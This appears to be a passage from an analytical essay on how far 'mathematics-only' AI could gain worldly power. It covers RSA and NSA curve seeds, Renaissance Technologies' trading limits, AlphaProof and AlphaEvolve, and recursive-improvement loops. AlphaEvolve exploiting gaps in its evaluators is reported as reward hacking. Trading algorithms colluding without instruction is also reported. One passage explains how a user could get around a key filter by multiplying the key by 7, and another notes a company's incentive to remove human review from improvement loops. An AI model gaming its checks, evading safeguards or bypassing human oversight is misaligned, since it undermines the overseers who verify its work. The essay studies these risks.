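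Those people work for two companies and some governments, much as Bletchley's secrets belonged to Churchill and his commanders. In most of the other cases, slow institutions limit what a mathematical result can do, but here they give an attacker more time because they slow the defence more than the attack. Someone with a working method needs enough computing power and a target, while the defenders have to persuade thousands of organisations to replace their software. US standards allow RSA until the end of 2035. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

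### Where the NSA's seeds came from

The main alternative to RSA uses elliptic curves, which also appear in Wiles's proof. In 2000 the United States adopted a standard that recommended a list of curves, most of which the NSA had produced by scrambling numbers called seeds. The scrambling is supposed to show that nobody picked a curve on purpose, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from. If it had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and published one that gave a weak curve.

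People had searched for the origin of the seeds for years, guided by an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. According to Anthropic, the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

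If the NSA took whatever the generator produced, it had little opportunity to choose, so a backdoor is much less plausible than before. The result also shows why guessing the right method matters more than speed. A 160-bit seed has far too many possible values for anyone to search, but a clock that counts seconds takes only about 32 million values in a year, which a laptop can try quickly once someone guesses the right generator. People testing joke phrases would have found nothing even with a million times as much computing power.

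### What a mathematics-only system could break

A strict mathematics-only AI could not have recovered the seeds, because the answer depended on what some people at the NSA did with a computer in the 1990s. It would also have been little use at Bletchley, except for pieces such as Rejewski's equations, once somebody had collected the messages and written the equations down. It could not have moved CADO-NFS to GPUs, since it would know nothing about GPUs or existing software. Claude and Devin are general-purpose systems, and the September records depended on this kind of knowledge.

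But the strict system could break an RSA key even if it had no information about codes. In von Neumann's case, a physicist had to turn an explosion into equations before mathematicians could help, whereas the owner of an RSA key has already turned the secret into a mathematical problem and published it. A user could enter the published number, ask for its factors, check them by multiplying, and start reading messages. The bank or ministry that owns the key would not have to agree. The user would still need to intercept messages, but the NSA warns in its advisory that adversaries are already storing encrypted ones to read later.

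A mathematics-only AI would first have to find a method far better than the sieve, and there is no evidence that any could. A strict one would have to start without even the sieve, because it learns nothing from human mathematics. If one did find such a method, its ignorance of the world might protect people from the system itself, but not from other people who used the method.

It would also remove one safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening protections that stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A general-purpose model can at least try to infer what a number is for. The builders of a strict system would have to put a filter in front of it, perhaps one that refuses any number on a list of public keys. But a user could multiply the key by 7 before submitting it. For example, a filter that blocked 33 would let 231 through, and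 the user could discard the 7 from the resulting factors and keep 3 and 11.

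## Renaissance Technologies: mathematics turned into money

James Simons (1938–2024) broke codes in the 1960s at a research institute that worked for the NSA, until it fired him in 1968 for publicly opposing the Vietnam War. Ten years later he started a firm that, unlike the institute, could act on its own results, because acting on a good prediction only required buying or selling.

Renaissance Technologies is probably the clearest case of mathematicians gaining worldly power through calculation. It is also a useful case for considering what copying would change, because the firm stayed small even though it could afford to hire almost any mathematician it wanted.

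### Twelve years without a formula

Simons was a geometer. He earned a doctorate at 23, ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, and in 1974 published a paper with Shiing-Shen Chern that later became important in physics. In 1978, at 40, he left the university to trade currencies.

One of his first partners was Leonard Baum, a friend from codebreaking who had helped invent a way of inferring hidden states from visible signs. The same mathematics could help a codebreaker infer a machine's settings from scrambled letters or help a trader infer from prices what kind of market produced them. But Baum preferred to trade on his own judgement, and he left in 1984 after heavy losses.

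According to *The Man Who Solved the Market* (Zuckerman, 2023; first published 2019), by the autumn of 1990 Simons had been looking for a reliable method for twelve years. A year earlier, his results had been so bad that he had to stop trading. He and the game theorist Elwyn Berlekamp then built a computer model that chose trades from past prices. Even Berlekamp couldn't fully explain some of its choices.

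In 1993 Simons hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM. Their share-trading system kept losing money until a young programmer, David Magerman, found that it used an old, fixed value of a share index instead of the current one.

The firm's main fund, Medallion, averaged returns of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and Zuckerman puts its trading profits at more than $100 billion. Renaissance had only about 300 employees. The finance professor Bradford Cornell examined the record in a paper, "Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?" According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the fund did not have a losing year before fees in those 31 years, and Cornell had never seen anything like it in thousands of papers. He found that the fund's returns did not tend to rise and fall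 with the stock market, so they were not simply a reward for taking the market's risks.

### What the firm needed besides mathematics

Renaissance needed historical price data to find patterns. Sandor Straus, an early employee, spent years collecting and cleaning price records that most traders thought worthless. The firm also needed capital, which at first came partly from outside investors, and it relied on brokers and banks to carry out its trades.

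Renaissance needed legal standing too, because the thirty-page secrecy agreements it made employees sign were worthless unless a court would enforce them. The law could also cost the firm's owners a lot of money. From 2005, Medallion used contracts with banks, called basket options, that affected how much tax its investors paid on trades that sometimes lasted seconds. Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* reports that in 2021 Simons, Mercer and others agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a dispute with the US tax authorities over these contracts, about as much as the firm's trading had been earning in a year.

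Knowledge of finance mattered much less. Basar (2023), in *Renaissance Technologies CEO says Investing is 'Giant Problem in Math'*, reports that Brown had nothing to do with finance until he was 38, and that the firm hires mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with no background in it. Simons hired them more for their scientific thinking than for their mathematics. In an interview quoted in Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies*, he said that thinking this way makes scientists less likely to accept a winning strategy that "might be a mere statistical fluke".

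### What the money bought

While von Neumann had one vote of five on the Atomic Energy Commission, Simons could pay for a whole field of research without asking anyone. He subsidised the salaries of thousands of mathematics and science teachers in public schools, and funded work on autism and on the origins of life. The foundation he started with his wife Marilyn had more than $5 billion in 2022.

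Mercer put his money into politics. He was Donald Trump's biggest financial supporter in 2016, and he got Steve Bannon and Kellyanne Conway into the campaign when it was in trouble. Zuckerman thinks Mercer may be the individual most responsible for Trump's victory, but this is hard to test because the election was so close that many people could claim credit. Zuckerman also says that companies linked to the Mercer family played a key part in Britain's vote to leave the European Union. Britain's Information Commissioner later found that the best known of them, Cambridge Analytica, had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

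Colleagues could object, but the results were mixed. Renaissance fired Magerman after he attacked Mercer's politics. He sued, and the firm settled by letting him invest in Medallion, according to a CFA Institute review of Zuckerman's book. But Mercer stepped down as co-chief executive in 2017, after his politics had damaged morale.

Simons gave heavily to Hillary Clinton's campaign, so profits from the same fund helped pay for both sides of the election. The money was split because the firm's owners disagreed. If copies of an AI system had earned it for one owner, all of it could have gone to one side.

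### Why Renaissance turned money away

Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988, growing at the fund's returns before fees, would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018. At the same rate, the approximately $20 million the fund began with would have become about $80 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed companies.

Medallion's actual profits were about 800 times smaller, because it paid out most of what it earned instead of reinvesting it. It closed to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned all outsiders' money by 2005. For years Renaissance kept the fund at about $10 billion. By 2021 the fund held about $15 billion, which belonged to employees and a few of their friends and relatives.

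The reason is that trading moves prices. A trader who wants a lot of shares soon runs out of people willing to sell at today's price and has to offer more. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives the usual formula for how far an order of size Q moves the price on average:

I(Q) = Yσ√(Q/V).

Here σ is how much the price typically moves in a day, V is the amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant, usually around 1. If a share typically moves 2% in a day, then buying 1% of the day's volume moves its price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% moves it by about 0.4%. The formula does not include the time the trader takes over the order, so trading faster or slower doesn't change the price move much.

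Skill does not seem to change the shape of the curve either. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated the exponent δ in Q^δ, the growth of price impact with order size Q, where a square root means δ = 0.5. Across 2,299 datasets on individual shares, the average δ was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. Across 1,293 active traders it was 0.493, and the differences between traders were no larger than chance would explain.

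This is enough to work out the best size for a trade. Suppose that a strategy predicts a price rise of a, its edge, and that trading an amount Q costs k√Q per dollar. The profit is

P = Q(a − k√Q) = aQ − kQ^(3/2).

The profit is greatest when its derivative, a − (3/2)k√Q, is zero, which means k√Q = 2a/3. Impact therefore uses up two thirds of the edge at the best size, as *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) also finds for large orders. The best size is Q = 4a²/(9k²), which gives a profit of 4a³/(27k²).

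For example, take an edge of 0.3% and suppose that a $1 million trade costs 0.1%.

| Size of trade | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | $2,000 |
| $4 million | 0.2% | $4,000 |
| $9 million | 0.3% | $0 |
| $16 million | 0.4% | −$16,000 |

These formulas don't include the number of researchers, so if Renaissance had doubled its staff, the best size for this trade would still have been $4 million. More traders could even reduce the profit. If two copies of an AI trader each put $4 million into the same trade without knowing about the other, impact rises to 0.283% and they make about $1,400 between them, less than one copy would have made alone. Three copies together lose about $5,600.

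More researchers can still help by improving the prediction. Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling a multiplies the profit by eight. They can also look for cheaper ways to trade, since halving k quadruples the profit, and for new strategies in other markets.

Renaissance had good researchers and a strong incentive to look for ways to repeat Medallion's success with more money, but the record of its larger funds suggests how hard this is. These funds take outsiders' money and hold investments for longer than Medallion does. Institutional Investor reports that Cornell found the returns of two of them "relatively mundane". In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the firm's main stock fund for outsiders lost about 20%.

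### A million researchers and one history of prices

Copies of a capable general-purpose model would have sped up Renaissance's early work. They could have cleaned Straus's data in days, and one of them would probably have noticed the wrong number in Brown and Mercer's program. They could also test far more possible patterns than 300 people can.

But a larger search finds more flukes. If copies test a million worthless patterns against a standard that such patterns pass one time in a thousand, about a thousand will pass. A stricter standard, such as one in a billion, would let fewer through but requires more data. Mercer once told a friend that the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. A pattern that good needs about 42,000 independent trades to meet the one-in-a-thousand standard, and about 160,000 to meet the one-in-a-billion one.

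No number of copies can produce those extra trades, because markets have only one history. A mathematician who doubts a lemma can try to prove it again and check the proof in Lean, but a trader who doubts a pattern may have to wait for new prices. By then, other people may have found the pattern and traded on it until it stopped being profitable.

There is little public evidence yet that AI agents can do what Renaissance did. In October and November 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Four lost money, one more than 60%. The contest was very short, and models have improved a great deal since. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* lists Renaissance among the few big hedge funds that made money in October 2026, but one month proves very little about Renaissance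 or AI agents.

### When the copies belong to rivals

If one firm owns all the copies, it can tell them to trade $4 million in total. Copies that belong to different firms are rivals, and each gains by trading a bit more than is best for the group. If n rivals each choose the size that maximises their own profit, impact uses up 2n/(2n + 1) of the edge. That is two thirds for one trader, as before, and about 95% for ten. Together, the ten earn only about 29% of what one trader would earn alone. Such competition would keep AI traders from getting very rich.

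Trading algorithms may learn not to compete with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning algorithms traded on private information about an asset's value. Such algorithms try different actions and learn to repeat the profitable ones. The algorithms in the simulation traded cautiously and made higher profits than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

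This happened in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, an unusually large price move was a sign that someone had traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made trading aggressively first unprofitable. When there was more noise, the algorithms made a mistake that happened to be profitable. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and after such a loss an algorithm stopped trying aggressive trades, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Since all the algorithms made the same mistake, they all held back.

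Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and asks how it can exist without one. He is right about the word, and the definition matters in law because American rules against price-fixing mostly require an agreement. But other traders lose just as much whatever it is called. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. Regulators who look for incriminating messages between these algorithms will not find any.

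The experiment was a simulation with simple algorithms, so it doesn't show that real markets already work like this. Still, it weakens one argument for mathematics-only AI. The algorithms had no data about people and could not have deceived anyone, but they behaved like a cartel once somebody connected them to a market. (Copies of one model may be especially prone to this, for the reasons in the case on cheating among AI agents.)

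Shared trading habits can also cause losses. In August 2007, several funds that had found similar patterns sold similar shares at once, and Renaissance was among the firms that suddenly lost money. If many firms rent the same model, its copies may well find the same patterns and rush to sell at the same time.

### What a mathematics-only system would be missing

A strict mathematics-only AI could have proved theorems about Baum's method and worked out the two-thirds rule in a moment. It could not have obtained any prices on its own, but somebody could give it a list of them, without saying what the numbers were, and ask it to predict the next one. Its lack of economic knowledge might not have mattered much, because Simons did not know how to analyse a company either.

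This resembles giving it an RSA key, but a key contains everything needed to find the answer, while tomorrow's price depends partly on events that past prices don't reflect. The user would also have to keep supplying new prices, and a system that continually learns from market data is no longer a mathematics-only AI. Training a loose version on research papers would teach it about hidden states and price impact, but wouldn't give it current prices either.

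The user would have to provide the capital and the trading account, sign the contracts, and deal with the tax authorities. A general-purpose agent could do more of this itself. The exchange that Nof1 used identifies its customers only by a cryptographic key, which a program can hold, so an agent with some money could start trading there without a broker's consent.

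## AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve: proofs that stay in mathematics and algorithms that get installed

Simons needed a trading account before he could earn money from a good prediction. Most mathematical results have no comparable route to use, so it is hard to tell whether they change so little because mathematicians are few and slow or because nobody has a way to use them. Two systems from Google DeepMind help separate these explanations. AlphaProof searches for proofs, which Lean checks, and AlphaEvolve searches for programs, which another program scores. Both test many candidates in parallel. AlphaProof's results stayed in mathematics, but engineers installed some of AlphaEvolve's programs in Google's data centres.

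Both systems are now out of date. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two newer systems had each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition, with proofs in Lean. The general-purpose models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have since gone much further.

### How AlphaProof learned

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a six-problem contest for school students. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the contest. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes AlphaProof's method.

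AlphaProof learned by trial and error. It got a reward of 1 when Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise, so it needed a huge supply of practice problems. People had written too few in Lean, so DeepMind had a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, translate existing problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Gemini started from about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions. It produced many translations of each, about 80 million Lean statements in all. Some were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it.

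*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the search for a proof as a kind of game. A position consists of a goal and the facts already proved. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that replaces the goal with simpler ones. The induction tactic, for example, turns a claim about every natural number into two goals, one for the number 0 and one for the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how far each new position is from a finished proof. Lean carries out the tactics and rejects any that don't apply. The search then spends most of its time on the promising branches, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess. When a tactic creates several goals, as induction does, AlphaProof has to prove all of them.

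For the hardest problems, it also practised during the contest. Gemini generated a very large number of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trained on those alongside the original. The first problem of 2024 asks which real numbers α make

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. One natural variant assumes that α is a whole number. The sum is then αn(n + 1)/2, and dividing by n gives α(n + 1)/2, which is a whole number for every n exactly when α is even. The even numbers are also the answer to the full problem, so a system that has solved the variant already has a good idea of what to prove.

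AlphaProof's main training used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and training on variants of each hard problem took hundreds of TPU-days. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of the Olympiad problems, whereas the students had nine hours for all six. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof is among the closest real systems to a mathematics-only AI, but its training data was not strictly mathematical. Its network started as a language model trained on public computer code and mathematical text, and then on Lean proofs written by people. The code was the main non-mathematical data, and both code and textbooks contain ordinary English. Gemini, which supplied the exercises and variants, was trained on far more human writing. However, AlphaProof output only Lean proofs. It could not send messages or choose what to work on, and its proofs affected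 nothing outside mathematics except DeepMind's reputation.

### What AlphaEvolve found and what Google installed

A person sets the problem for AlphaEvolve and supplies two programs: a first attempt, which can be crude, and an evaluator that scores any candidate (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and Gemini models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs the changed programs, and the good ones join a database from which AlphaEvolve draws programs for the next prompts.

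AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the arrangement and again on the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

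Splitting larger matrices into blocks in the same way compounds the saving. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows six rounds of splitting into 4 × 4 blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. That doesn't guarantee a faster program, because computers also spend time adding and moving numbers.

One of the algorithms that Google installed helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room for more work, and that room is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for matching jobs to machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

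AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. This sped up one piece of Gemini's code by 23% and cut training time by 1%, so that piece had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. A third result removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, and was adopted after engineers' tests confirmed that the circuit still worked.

### Sixty-seven problems with Terence Tao

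Later in 2025 Terence Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), reports that it matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to work out, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

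AlphaEvolve beat the previous record on a test problem much sooner with 20 parallel search threads than with two, but it made more calls to the language model in total. A better model usually produced better suggestions, but adding a weaker one sometimes helped, perhaps because its suggestions were different.

Expert advice also made a big difference. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of small set in a plane with q² points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out only about q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large, and it soon found such sets. Like the rumour that reached OpenAI, the hint revealed only what could be done and included no method.

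Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average. That is quick, but it assumes somebody can write down exactly what counts as a good answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints they had not thought to state, so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also exploited gaps in the evaluators. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by checking it at many points, a search can find a function that is positive at those points but negative between them.

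On one problem the two DeepMind systems worked together. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the question is how few points it needs. The team looked at three-dimensional grids in which each coordinate counts round like a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

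### Whether scale or the channel made the difference

AlphaEvolve has had more effect on the world than AlphaProof, but there is no sign that this is because it did more searching. AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of statements, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language models. The comparison is rough because a single AlphaEvolve candidate can take 100 hours of computing to score, and neither figure includes the computing used to train Gemini.

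AlphaEvolve had a channel, meaning people and machines through which its results could change something outside mathematics. Google owned the data centres, its engineers could read and test the scheduling rule, and the company saved money by using it. Nobody had a comparable use for a proof of an Olympiad problem.

AlphaEvolve's own results make a fairer test, because they came from the same search method and the same models. The 48-multiplication method is much more interesting to a mathematician than a rule for placing jobs on machines, but the rule frees 7,000 processors for every million that Google runs. A company with ten servers would gain almost nothing from the same rule. The size of the effect therefore depended mainly on how many machines the rule was applied to.

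Scale still matters because a larger search is more likely to find a rule worth installing. It matters more as the number of machines that could run such a rule grows. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to outside businesses, so each customer who can write an evaluator adds their own machines. For AlphaProof, by contrast, a thousand times more computation would have meant more medals and more theorems.

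So the argument from human mathematicians holds up well for theorems that nobody can use, but not for results like the scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve relied on Gemini, a general-purpose model, but placing jobs on machines is essentially a packing problem. As with an RSA key, an engineer could give the problem to a strict mathematics-only AI as a list of numbers and a score to maximise, then install the answer.

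### When mathematics makes more mathematicians

A human mathematician cannot use a theorem to produce more mathematicians, but an AI system can find a better algorithm that lets the same chips run more copies of it. If Google had used its recovered capacity only to run agents, it could have run 10,070 for every 10,000 it ran before. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it runs on.

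AlphaEvolve's predecessor, AlphaTensor, shows that such a system can work with very little knowledge. DeepMind turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a single-player game, and AlphaTensor learned to play it without any human text. AlphaTensor was therefore close to a strict mathematics-only AI, although it could do only one kind of problem. Google DeepMind notes that its improvement for 4 × 4 matrices worked only in arithmetic with 0s and 1s.

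AlphaEvolve's installed results could not have sustained a loop in which more copies find better algorithms, which allow still more copies, because each result had a ceiling. A new scheduling rule can't recover more capacity than the old rule wasted, and even an infinitely fast version of the Gemini code would have saved only a twentieth of the training time. A loop needs a steady supply of new improvements, and it speeds up only if the extra copies make up for later improvements being harder to find.

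A short example shows where the line is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Suppose AI copies do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and the first doubling of copies per chip takes a year. Twice as many copies then work 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The second doubling takes less than a year if it requires less than 1.46 times as much work as the first, and a year or more otherwise.

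| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 1.46 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 16.4 | 22.4 | 30.6 |

In the bottom row, the loop gradually dies out. In the top row, the waiting times shrink so quickly that the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about five and a half years. That can't happen, so some other limit, such as the minimum computation a copy needs, would have to stop the loop first.

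The break-even figure is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. It would rise from 1.46 to 2 if each improvement also reduced the compute needed for experiments by the same factor. But some improvements help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A loop that runs on a fixed number of chips would gain less from such methods than past progress suggests, though he thinks the difference is small.

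The channel also slows the loop. People wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators, tested its results and installed them. If that work takes three months per round, each round takes at least three months, however many copies are running. A company that wanted a faster loop would have an obvious reason to leave the people out.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and many people took this as a sign that such a loop had begun. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not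 plateauing*).

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to always giving the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

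METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI's base models have started to improve much faster, but we can infer little from this about how many copies its chips can run. A company can lower the loss by training a larger model, but a larger model usually takes more computation to run, so the same chips could run fewer copies. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which OpenAI did not publish.

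The record also doesn't show who or what caused the improvement. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. But gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, an online forum comment, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on computing power it had not yet used. This explanation fits the timing well, and anyone who sees a feedback loop in the data would first need to show why it is wrong.

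Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also questions the measurement, because OpenAI used a small set of test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He doubts that the acceleration is an illusion. But by his reading of the chart, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable, so the chart leaves out much of the improvement.

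Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download, and estimates that capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best of these models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, says that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and gives this as a reason for caution about using loss alone to limit AI development.

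The broad capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this difference may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR calls this a hypothesis.

Better evidence about the loop would come from inside the companies. Tadepalli discusses a METR report estimating that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. He argues that the company would also have bought more computing power for experiments because its researchers were more productive, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. Even the lower figure would be a large effect, but it would come from general-purpose models that write code and run experiments.

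A mathematics-only AI could contribute to less of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, designs and methods account for about a third of the combined gain. A mathematics-only AI might help to find better training methods if somebody stated the problem for it, but it couldn't judge which web pages are worth learning from.
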